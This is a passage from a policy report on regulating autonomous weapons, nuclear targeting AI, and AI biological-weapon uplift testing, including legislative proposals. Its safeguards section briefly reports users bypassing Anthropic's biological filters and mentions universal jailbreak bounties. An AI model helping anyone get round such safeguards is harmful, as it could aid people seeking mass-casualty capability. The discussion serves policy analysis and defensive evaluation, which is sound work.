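Gillibrand's bill tries to control this earlier stage. Liang says it would ban using AI to target nuclear weapons, which the committee's text does not do. Another part of the U.S. Senate bill classes AI used to select nuclear targets, or to carry out a launch, as a "high-consequence" application. Such AI would need the same senior approval as targeting software, and Congress would normally get 15 days' notice. In extraordinary circumstances, the department could notify Congress up to 48 hours after first using it. It seems odd to set up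 an approval process for something the bill bans, so the process is presumably for software that helps a human planner without selecting the target.

A good strategic argument supports keeping AI out of nuclear targeting even if humans make every decision. Countries hide some missiles on trucks so that the missiles can survive a first strike. If a country believes that a rival's AI can find its trucks, it may move towards launching early, before it loses them. But targeting also includes checking that a site is still military and estimating how many civilians an attack would kill. A complete ban would forbid software for these tasks too, even though its results might lead a planner to take a target off the list.

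A more limited prohibition would probably work better. Congress could forbid software from recommending or ranking nuclear responses during a crisis, and require human briefers to always present waiting as an option. It could leave planning tools used months in advance to Gillibrand's approval process, because somebody has time to find their mistakes.

### Banning some autonomous weapons

A ban on all autonomous weapons would cover missile defences too, so the usual proposal is a two-tier approach, in which states ban some of these weapons and regulate the rest.

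The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects are too unpredictable and those that directly target people, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). States would restrict the rest, for instance by limiting the types of target, the area and the length of the attack. The ICRC's main legal concern is that whoever activates an autonomous weapon may not know what it will hit, or where and when. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that the laws of war still require that person to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm.

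No army openly asks for an unpredictable weapon, so states should give up little by banning them. But it is hard to set the threshold, because every weapon sometimes misses, and a navy might trust a system over open sea that it would never use near a port. The ban would therefore have to apply to combinations of weapon and place. Only testing can identify these combinations, so the ban would need a testing procedure to work in practice.

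A ban on targeting people is much easier to state, and it has a strong justification. A tank is a military object whatever its crew is doing, but a soldier who surrenders or falls wounded immediately becomes illegal to attack, and software would have to recognise that change from a gesture or posture. The UN human rights office also worries that such weapons will spread to armed groups and criminals unless states prohibit them.

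Armies may resist a ban on autonomous attacks against people because the weapons look useful. Both sides in Ukraine use drones to hunt individual soldiers, and an army short of pilots would like drones that can do this without one. Unlike the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, made under the same UN convention, this ban would require armies to give up something they might use every day.

### The Geneva talks

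States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and other arms. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can veto a decision. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States of repeatedly using this rule to block negotiations on a binding treaty. The rule does have a purpose, since a treaty that the main military powers rejected would not govern most of the weapons in question.

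From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked on the "elements" of an instrument without deciding whether it would be binding. The group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The American directive's definition requires only that the weapon can select and engage targets. Under the draft, a government could perhaps argue that a drone is not a lethal autonomous weapon because a person had identified the kind of target beforehand.

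An earlier version, from November 2024, included prohibitions as well as duties that apply throughout a weapon's life. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that this version would have forbidden states to use these weapons without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". Like the American "appropriate levels of human judgment", this wording would leave each government to judge its own compliance, even though it sounds like a ban.

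The group agreed on its final report on 4 September 2026, its Dutch chair later told a UN meeting. Türkiye accepted the report on the understanding that it created no new legal obligations, according to another UN transcript. In Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, the head of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, accuses the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text. According to a third-hand report in 1news.az's *UN conference fails to agree on ban on "killer robots"*, American and Russian diplomats removed a requirement that a human verify targets. If so, they removed one of the few parts that investigators could later have compared with records of an attack.

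The parties' Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, then had to decide what to do with the experts' work. Russia objected to letting observers such as the European Union and campaign groups take part, which prevented the conference from adopting an agenda, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine.

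CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed starting treaty negotiations. The ICRC and campaign groups wanted binding rules within a year. The United States proposed spending five years on a non-binding document.

The conference ended after 4 a.m. on 21 November with a compromise. The experts will develop an instrument over the next two years and recommend whether it should be binding. The conference president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "develop" instead. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the compromise a significant achievement and said that a binding treaty was still possible,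 while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

Both reactions are reasonable. The parties had never before agreed to develop an actual instrument, and they did it in a year when agreement on anything was difficult. But in 2028 the same governments will face the same question under the same consensus rule, with more autonomous weapons in use. According to activists cited by CNA, drones that can strike independently have already appeared in a few conflict zones, though not yet widely. A rule in 2028 might still come before armies depend on these weapons, but probably not by much.

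### Who wants a treaty

The General Assembly has no consensus rule, so its votes show more clearly where states stand, although its resolutions are not binding. All members vote on a resolution in the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, before it reaches the full Assembly. The figures below come from the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023), Arms Control Today's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) and The Straits Times.

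| Vote on autonomous weapons | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| Full Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| Full Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

Support has hardly changed, although the resolutions have become more demanding. The 2024 resolution only arranged informal talks in New York, while the 2026 one called for negotiations. The governments voting against have changed more. Belarus and Russia voted against in both 2023 and 2026, joined by India, Mali and Niger in 2023 and by Israel, North Korea and the United States in 2026.

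However, states find it easier to vote in New York than to make a commitment in Geneva. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that only 76 states supported moving to negotiations by September, 70 of them parties to the convention. By November, around 100 countries backed binding rules, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

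Russia says it opposes new rules because the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, according to The Insider's *Россия, США и другие военные державы заблокировали разработку обязательного договора ООН*. The United States has long made a similar argument, and adds that autonomy could make attacks more accurate and spare civilians. The laws of war do apply, but under them each army judges whether its own weapons can comply, and other governments want to check this.

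Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a French researcher quoted by The Straits Times, describes China's position as "carefully cultivated ambiguity". China has said since 2018 that it favours banning the use of fully autonomous weapons, but not their development. It has defined the weapons it would ban as ones that nobody can stop once they are running, that kill indiscriminately and learn to exceed their makers' expectations. Hardly any general would want such a weapon, so the ban would barely restrict China. China abstained in the 2026 vote.

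India, which has two nuclear-armed rivals on its borders, considers a binding treaty premature. It voted against the 2023 resolution partly because it didn't want a second set of talks competing with those in Geneva, where it has a veto. It did not vote against the 2026 resolution.

Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, gave the treaty supporters' main reason when he told the Geneva conference that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". Most of these states will never lead in military AI and can expect to face such weapons rather than own them. Ukraine depends heavily on drones, yet LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) lists it among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one. The Insider puts Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye in a middle group that wanted only a political commitment.

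Supporters could negotiate a treaty among themselves outside the convention, as many states did with landmines in 1997. Reuters reports that some observers and former military officials want governments to prepare for this. Such a treaty could be stricter and agreed sooner, and it might make the weapons less respectable even among states that refused to sign. But Russia and the United States would almost certainly stay out, and a country might hesitate to join if its neighbour had not.

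### Promises without a treaty

Governments have also tried to agree on good practice without making it law. The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024. They promised to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, to test systems for clearly defined tasks, to train the people who use them, and to be able to shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways. China, India and Russia did not join.

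The declaration bans nothing. The first version contained a commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, perhaps its only promise that would have worked as a prohibition, but the United States removed it before publishing the final version that November.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a parallel series of summits on responsible military AI. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 states, including China and the United States, endorsed a general call to action. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, a similar number endorsed a more detailed blueprint. The blueprint did mention human control of nuclear weapons, but China declined to endorse it.

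Support then fell sharply. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a list of 20 principles, which covered human responsibility for weapons, clear chains of command, testing and training. The signatories included Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine, but not China or the United States. Two months earlier, the United States had also been one of five states to vote against a General Assembly resolution on military AI. The resolution, which did little more than arrange further discussions, received 167 votes in favour.

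These promises still have some value when they match what an army already wants. No commander wants an untested targeting system, so a state may well keep a promise to test one, and a smaller country can copy the procedure instead of inventing its own. But the promises are weakest when a government sees an advantage in breaking them, which is also when a ban matters most. The American change of course shows how easily a new administration can lose interest in its predecessor's declaration.

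### What an inspector could see

Suppose an inspector opens two captured drones of the same model, one that follows a target its pilot has marked and one whose software chooses targets itself. Both contain a camera, a processor, a radio and a warhead, so they look the same.

Some hardware gives useful evidence about a drone's autonomy. A drone with no radio receiver or control cable cannot receive commands in flight, so nobody can supervise it or call it back. A drone without a camera or another sensor cannot pick out a moving truck. Many drones in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot. The cable shows that a person could have controlled the attack, but software could still have chosen the target while the pilot watched.

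Inspectors could ask to examine the software, but armies would refuse to show an enemy how to fool their weapons. Reading the code would also not be enough, because the behaviour of a modern image-recognition model comes from millions of numbers learned in training. Inspectors would have to run the model on test scenes to find out what the weapon attacks, and their results would apply only to the version they tested, which the army could later change.

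Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists, proposed another method in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). For each attack, the military would keep a sealed record of what the operator saw and ordered, and deposit a short digital fingerprint of that record with an international body. If somebody later questioned the attack, the military would hand over the record, and inspectors would compute its fingerprint again. If the record had been altered, the new fingerprint would not match the deposited one.

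This would let a government prove that a person had ordered an attack while keeping nearly all its records secret. But it can only show that nobody changed the record after the fingerprint was deposited. A government could invent the record beforehand, or never register the attack at all. A genuine record of somebody pressing a button every three seconds would also satisfy the inspectors without showing that the person had thought about any of the targets.

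In a war, investigators would mostly have to work from wreckage, leaked manuals, defectors and the attacks themselves. If a drone hits a vehicle that arrived after the drone lost its link, it probably chose the target itself. One such strike could be an accident, but dozens would be hard to explain as accidents. Anews notes that public evidence often does not establish how much humans were involved in a particular attack.

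A rule about results would be easier for investigators to check. If states banned autonomous attacks on people, repeated drone strikes on individual soldiers deep inside a heavily jammed area would be strong grounds for suspicion. A requirement for "context-appropriate" judgment gives investigators almost nothing to look for. Negotiators who want a rule that others can check should therefore prefer limits on targets, areas and times to general standards of control, even though those limits will sometimes forbid attacks that would otherwise be lawful.

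Compliance with a ban on AI launching nuclear weapons would be even harder to inspect, because no nuclear power would let foreigners examine its launch systems. But the ban may need less inspection. Leaders rarely want to hand their most important decision to a machine, so most have little reason to cheat. The most likely exception is a government whose leaders expect to be killed in the first minutes of a war. A rival could reduce their temptation to automate launch by not threatening to kill them.

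## Testing AI models for help with biological weapons

A chatbot that could help someone make a biological weapon could also help a student understand a failed experiment, so a flat ban on the underlying ability would also prevent many legitimate uses. AI companies have instead adopted rules that require them to add safeguards before releasing a model that can give a would-be attacker serious help. These rules work only if someone can tell when a model has become that capable, and testers cannot find out by asking volunteers to build a real weapon.

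### How a capability threshold works

To write a capability threshold, a company has to define the harm it fears, choose a test for the ability that could cause it, and decide which results trigger which safeguards.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic harm. CB-2 covers helping stronger teams, with some resources and expert members, to make new weapons with far worse effects than past disasters. CB-1 is close to OpenAI's "High" level for biology, which its 2025 Preparedness Framework defined as giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

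These definitions describe the harm fairly well but are vague about the trigger, because they put no number on "significant" or "meaningful" help. The company therefore has to judge from indirect evidence. It may compare the model's answers to laboratory questions with experts' answers, or ask people to write plans with and without the model's help. The safeguards are more concrete and usually include filters that block dangerous questions and answers, and stronger security against theft of the model's weights.

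### Why companies act before they have proof

In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. It had not concluded that the model needed them, but said it could no longer clearly rule that out. In one of its tests, people using the model scored about 2.5 times as high on written plans as people who had only the internet. OpenAI made a similar choice that July, when it treated ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

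The companies had good reasons not to wait. Adding safeguards too early annoys some biologists with refusals, but adding them too late could let someone use the model to prepare an attack. Good evidence also takes months to collect, and a company wants to release its model in the meantime. Once a model answers test questions as well as experts do, those questions can no longer show that it is safe.

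In practice this reverses the burden of proof, much as the stricter versions of the precautionary principle do. The company applies the safeguards unless its tests show they are unnecessary. This approach is sensible when the safeguards affect only a narrow set of questions. Banning a model on the same basis would be much harder to defend, because almost no test can prove that a capable model is harmless.

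### Measuring uplift

Uplift is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a task, compared with using the tools they would otherwise have. If 10 people in 100 succeed using the internet and 15 in 100 succeed using both the internet and AI, the uplift is 1.5 times, or five percentage points. The two measures can give very different impressions. A rise from 1 to 2 percent and a rise from 40 to 80 percent are both doublings, but the first adds one success per 100 attempts and the second adds 40.

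The result also depends on what the model is compared with. OpenAI's 2025 framework compared models with the tools available in 2021, before modern chatbots. Comparing each new model only with the previous one would hide a gradual increase. If each of five generations made novices 1.2 times as likely to succeed as the last, no single step would look alarming, but novices would end up about 2.5 times as likely to succeed.

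Safeguards can distort the measurement too. SecureBio designs biological tests for AI, and its essay *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that some newer models score below older ones from the same family because they refuse risky questions. A low score may therefore mean that the model lacks the knowledge or only that it refuses to share it. The difference is very important if someone bypasses the refusals or steals the model. To tell which is true, testers need a version without the safeguards, which usually only the developer can provide.

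AI models have greatly improved novices' accuracy on biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models. But an attacker would also have to work with living material, which these tasks did not involve.

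### The laboratory trial

The largest public trial of how much AI models help people with hands-on laboratory work took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the internet. One group of 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. The researchers blocked AI tools for the other 76.

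Each participant had up to 156 hours over eight weeks to work on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a kind used in gene therapy, not a dangerous pathogen. Nobody taught the participants the methods, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

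AI users did somewhat better in other ways. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of them succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. They also tended to get further before failing. The researchers tracked 22 steps across four of the tasks, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

The researchers also combined the tasks in a statistical model to get a more sensitive estimate. In this analysis, success at a typical task was about 1.4 times as likely with AI, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62. Because they chose the analysis after seeing the results, it is weaker evidence than the main result would have been with more completions.

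Small gains on each task could in principle compound. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 on each of three independent tasks, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by 1.4³, or about 2.7. The trial showed no sign of this. For the whole core sequence, the same statistical model estimated a factor of only 1.32, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35.

The participants' experience helps explain why good test scores did not lead to more completed work. The models often recommended incorrect DNA sequences and materials, and a novice may not know enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. Heavy users of AI did no better at growing cells than light users. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to find it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced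 it would have helped them.

### What nine completions can show

Only nine people in the trial completed the core sequence. If three more AI users had completed it, the AI group's success rate would have been about 1.4 times the other group's. If six more had instead of three, it would have been almost twice as high.

When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that many more people would finish, 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. Experts and experienced forecasters, surveyed separately, predicted 12 and 27 percent. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, meaning a rise from 6.6 to about 12 percent. By the standard formula, an 80 percent chance would have required roughly 310 people in each group, four times as many as the trial had.

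The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from the models it tested. If AI had raised novices' completion rate to the 27 percent that forecasters predicted, about 21 people in the AI group should have finished, but only four did. The results are still consistent with either a moderate benefit or none.

Whether a company should apply safeguards after such a result depends on the burden of proof. Suppose its threshold is a doubling of a novice's chance of success at a typical task. If the company needs evidence that the model has reached the threshold, the estimate of 1.4 is too low and the safeguards don't apply. If it needs to rule this out, they do apply, because 2 is well within the range of 0.74 to 2.62. If the threshold were a tripling, the safeguards wouldn't apply under either rule, because 3 is above the range.

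Real attackers could also do worse or better than the trial's participants. The trial provided an equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials and simplified some of the work, so a real novice would face more obstacles. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. A determined attacker might use the models better and could spend longer than the trial's eight weeks.

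No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to have been published. The participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, which their makers have since replaced. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The results came out in February 2026, about six months after the trial ended, and a company cannot wait that long before each release. It would be more practical to run quick computer tests on every new model and repeat the laboratory trial about once a year, to learn how far the quick tests overstate what people can do.

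### How close the danger is

SecureBio expects the danger to increase gradually, probably without one clear moment when a model becomes dangerous. It argues that a model that finds software flaws can do damage immediately, whereas biological harm also requires materials, equipment and practical work. SecureBio combines several tests into a Bio Capabilities Index, which has risen across successive generations of models. It therefore wants reliable testing in place now, with independent access to models and standard tests that give comparable results. It also wants advanced biological abilities blocked by default for users whose identity has not been verified.

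SecureBio designs tests of this kind, so it has an interest in seeing more of them. The main difficulty, raised by a reader replying to the essay, is proving that a higher-scoring model makes a non-expert more dangerous in a real laboratory. The Hong trial suggests the connection is fairly weak, at least for novices using 2025 models.

Others put more weight on the physical barriers. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) points out that somebody must make and test an AI-generated design before anyone knows whether it works. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology (AIxBio)*, a one-page proposal from 2025, judged the present risks low but expected them to grow. The Hong trial's results support this view, since most participants failed even in a well-stocked laboratory.

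However, more than half of the trial's participants without AI managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. Some practical skills may therefore be a weaker barrier than biologists suppose, with or without a chatbot. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* argues that physical obstacles still matter but are weakening, partly because of open models outside any company's control and uneven screening by companies that sell DNA.

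A third group thinks that AI already increases the risk of biological weapons. Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argued this in a 2025 RAND paper about the models then available. They think that companies exaggerate the importance of skills that can't be put into words, and that a model can therefore explain much of what an attacker needs to know. In the Hong trial, people who had good explanations available still usually failed, which counts against the strongest version of this claim. But the trial tested novices, and AI could help someone with laboratory training more, because that person is better able to notice a wrong answer and ask a useful follow-up question.

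Some of this disagreement comes from setting thresholds for different abilities. By 2025, models could answer a virologist's questions as well as a virologist, but no published evidence shows that they make many more novices succeed at lab work. The gradual view fits the evidence best, but it makes thresholds harder to defend, because any line drawn along a gradual increase is partly arbitrary. Companies still need a threshold to decide whether to release a model with or without safeguards.

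### When users get around the safeguards

Testing can show a company when to add safeguards, but the safeguards also have to work. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that people had bypassed its biological safeguards, including those meant to keep users in certain parts of the world from reaching its models. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic described these people as "working scientists" and did not claim they intended harm.

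The report is worrying because people with worse intentions might use the same methods. It also shows how hard it is to tell a dangerous user from a legitimate one, since both may ask the same questions and a scientist may evade a filter because it blocks ordinary work. Checking users' identities would help with both problems, because verified researchers could get fuller answers and the company would know whom to investigate. But the checks would slow access for students and for scientists outside large institutions, and they would not cover models that anyone can download.

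OpenAI pays people to find weaknesses in its biological safeguards, offering up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across many questions. If many skilled people try and fail, that is useful evidence that the safeguards work, but outsiders need to know how hard they tried.

All of this is voluntary. OpenAI published a new framework for biological and other severe risks in May 2026, but it can change that framework. The Belfer Center warns that such promises are vulnerable to competitive pressure. If a rival releases a model with fewer restrictions, a company will be tempted to interpret its own threshold more loosely, and the vague wording makes that easy.

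### Making the tests a legal duty

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed writing tests like these into law as part of a policy framework covering biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. The framework also set out ways for society to prepare for threats that are not prevented. Anthropic later pitched lawmakers a draft bill that builds on the framework. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the framework's rules would cover only companies that develop very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or budget more than $1 billion a year for AI research.

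Under Anthropic's draft, the developer would test its own models, and outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review both the developer and the models. Only a federal judge could halt a model, at the department's request, and no other federal agency could suspend it. Anthropic has an obvious interest in requiring a judge, because the government had already restricted its models in June, but the requirement would also protect its competitors from an official with a grudge.

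Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. The bill would give the government more power. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which leaves out most specialised biological design tools. Large developers would publish a framework with their own risk thresholds, test each model against them, and pay an outside auditor to check every year that they had followed the framework. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for these frameworks.

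An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own rules can do little about weak rules. The bill therefore adds a stronger check for the largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A licensed "independent verification organization" would judge whether their safeguards are good enough and report at least every six months. The organization could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. This gives it a reason to be careful, although the developer would still choose and presumably pay it.

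If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then issue an emergency order suspending or restricting the model's development, release or internal use. The order would take effect as soon as the company received it, without a judge's prior approval. It could be narrow, for example blocking access for certain users until the company adds a safeguard.

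Some of the bill's definitions fit biology badly. A catastrophic risk must involve "not publicly available" help with a weapon, and the bill excludes information available elsewhere in substantially similar form. This sensibly exempts a model that repeats a textbook. But much of the help a novice gets from AI may consist of explaining published methods and working out what went wrong. A company could argue that such help doesn't count because every fact in it was already public. Congress could avoid this by basing the test on how much the help raises a person's chance of success, instead of whether each piece of information was new.

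The bill's test of adequate safeguards also weighs a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risks. A model that speeds up drug discovery could therefore pass even if it gave attackers some help. That may be the right decision in some cases, but the verifier would have to weigh future medicines against a small chance of an epidemic, and reasonable people could reach very different answers.

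The bill would let the Commerce Department raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power, the bill would not cover them. California made the same mistake with the cost threshold in SB 1047.

Trahan and Obernolte, the bill's authors, disagree about revising it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes. She would add requirements on AI systems that help build their successors, expand incident reporting, and override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the original bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on subjects such as outside audits. Under Trahan's version,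 a state could presumably demand stricter biological tests than Congress does. She published a summary on 19 November, but no bill text had appeared a week later. The reported changes do not add a new trigger for biological risks or give a different official the power to stop a model.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security proposes much narrower legislation, limited to AI that could help create pathogens capable of causing mass casualties worldwide. Government and industry would develop standard tests, and federal oversight of dangerous biological research would extend to work done on computers and in private companies. The proposal does not specify who would run the tests, what result would require action, or who could stop a release. The United States has largely not adopted the idea of overseeing computer work. A federal policy of July 2026 does not cover purely computational research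 unless it involves an entity of concern, such as a country the government distrusts.

| Framework | Who tests | What triggers action | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | The company, sometimes with outside help | The company's own threshold, or being unable to rule it out | The company |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The company, with reviews by registered evaluators | Foreseeable, imminent risk of mass injury or over $1 billion in damage | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
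| FRONTIER Act | The company; licensed verifiers assess the largest developers | Imminent catastrophic risk | The Secretary of Commerce |
| Johns Hopkins proposal | Not specified; government would help set standards | Not specified | Not specified |

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes another proposal, from Senator Mark Warner, that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, lead the testing and verification of models. It would also ban software meant to bypass AI safety controls, a ban that might need an exception for people who test those controls. The House "kill switch" bill bases shutdown orders on incidents, and Broadband Breakfast notes that these must occur outside structured testing, so a worrying laboratory result would not be enough. This approach suits biology poorly because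 the first clear incident could be an outbreak.

### From a test result to a decision

Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act both let the government stop a model only when the risk is imminent. This requirement limits abuse but is hard to apply to biology. If a trial found that an unreleased model triples novices' success, and nobody knew of any planned attack, the secretary could argue that releasing the model to millions of people makes a catastrophe imminent. The company could reply that no attack is on its way and an attacker would still need months of laboratory work.

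Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, supports the FRONTIER Act but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. This seems right for biological risks. An order to improve a filter is much less drastic than an order to withdraw a model, so it should need less evidence.

Under the FRONTIER Act, if the secretary has published methods relevant to the risk, the department must apply them before the secretary makes the finding that a final order requires. Officials could use this provision to publish a biological test in advance, including the comparison group, the range of uncertainty they will accept, and the result that requires more safeguards. In June, according to SecureBio, the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from its model Fable, after informal talks about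 whether users could get round the model's protections. With a published test, both sides would at least have known beforehand what the company had to show.

Even if Congress passed the bill quickly, the strongest checks might not take effect until about 18 months after it became law. The Commerce Department would have up to 180 days to write the rules for licensing verifiers, and the largest developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire one. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and possibly a House vote in December. Until a law takes effect, the companies will keep deciding for themselves when a model is too dangerous to release without safeguards.

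## Controls on biological data, DNA orders and laboratory work

Scientists can download many biological design tools and run them on their own, so company safeguards on chatbots don't cover these tools. ProteinMPNN, a popular protein design model, has fewer than two million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Leading chatbots have many thousands of times more. Anyone can run ProteinMPNN on an ordinary computer, and its makers cannot see what people design with it or cut off a suspicious user.

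Laws aimed at the largest AI models do not cover these tools either. Evo 2, a model of DNA that the Arc Institute in California released with several partners in February 2025, is one of the biggest biological models. Training it took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ computing operations, about a fiftieth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. President Biden's 2023 order on AI set a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. That threshold would have covered Evo 2, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

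Rules can apply at other points on the route from data to a living organism. Databases can restrict the most dangerous data, and developers can leave it out of training. Companies that make DNA to order can check what customers order and who they are. Research funders can refuse to pay for an experiment. The later checks work on any design, whether it came from Evo 2, a chatbot or a textbook, because a design has to become a physical sample before it can infect anybody.

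### Leaving data out

The Arc Institute trained Evo 2 on about 9 trillion letters of DNA but left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, animals and plants). The model performed poorly on these viruses. This safeguard costs little and doesn't require anyone to monitor users, but it also makes the model less useful for designing vaccines.

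Later research suggests that such exclusions are weak once a model's weights are public. Researchers recovered some of Evo 2's missing ability by training it further on viral sequences, and the excluded genomes remain in public databases. The exclusion probably still stops casual users. But Oliver Crook, a machine learning researcher, writes in FAS's collection of proposals that AI-enabled biology is specialised and needs considerable expertise. The people most able to misuse a design tool may therefore also be the most able to retrain it.

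Restricting data before publication could work better. In early 2026 a group of researchers proposed in *Science* that governments sort biological data into levels, like the biosafety levels for laboratories. Most data would stay open. The strictest levels would cover new data that link changes in a pathogen's genes to how easily it spreads or how ill it makes people. Scientists would need approval and a secure computing system to use these data.

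The proposal concentrates on new data because nobody can withdraw a genome that thousands of people have already downloaded. Rules on data must therefore come early to have much effect. That requires somebody to judge how dangerous a dataset is before scientists have fully explored it, and a cautious official could withhold results that other laboratories need.

Two pairs of bills introduced in Congress in September 2026 would have CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, help protect biotechnology facilities and genetic data systems from malicious actors, according to The Legal 500's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology And Biomanufacturing As Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Better security would make the data harder to steal, but it wouldn't determine which scientists may train a model on that data.

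### What design tools can do

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, assessed biological AI tools in a 2025 report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*. According to *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), an account by a blogger at the University of Virginia, the report found that existing models could design simple biological molecules, including toxins, but were far from being able to design a new pathogen that could reproduce itself.

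The National Academies recommended watching for specific developments instead of restricting the tools immediately. The Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of CAISI, would check for a list of conditions. For example, if scientists assembled good data linking viral genomes to how outbreaks spread, officials would look for models that could predict transmissibility. Data are a useful early warning because developers need them before they can train a capable model.

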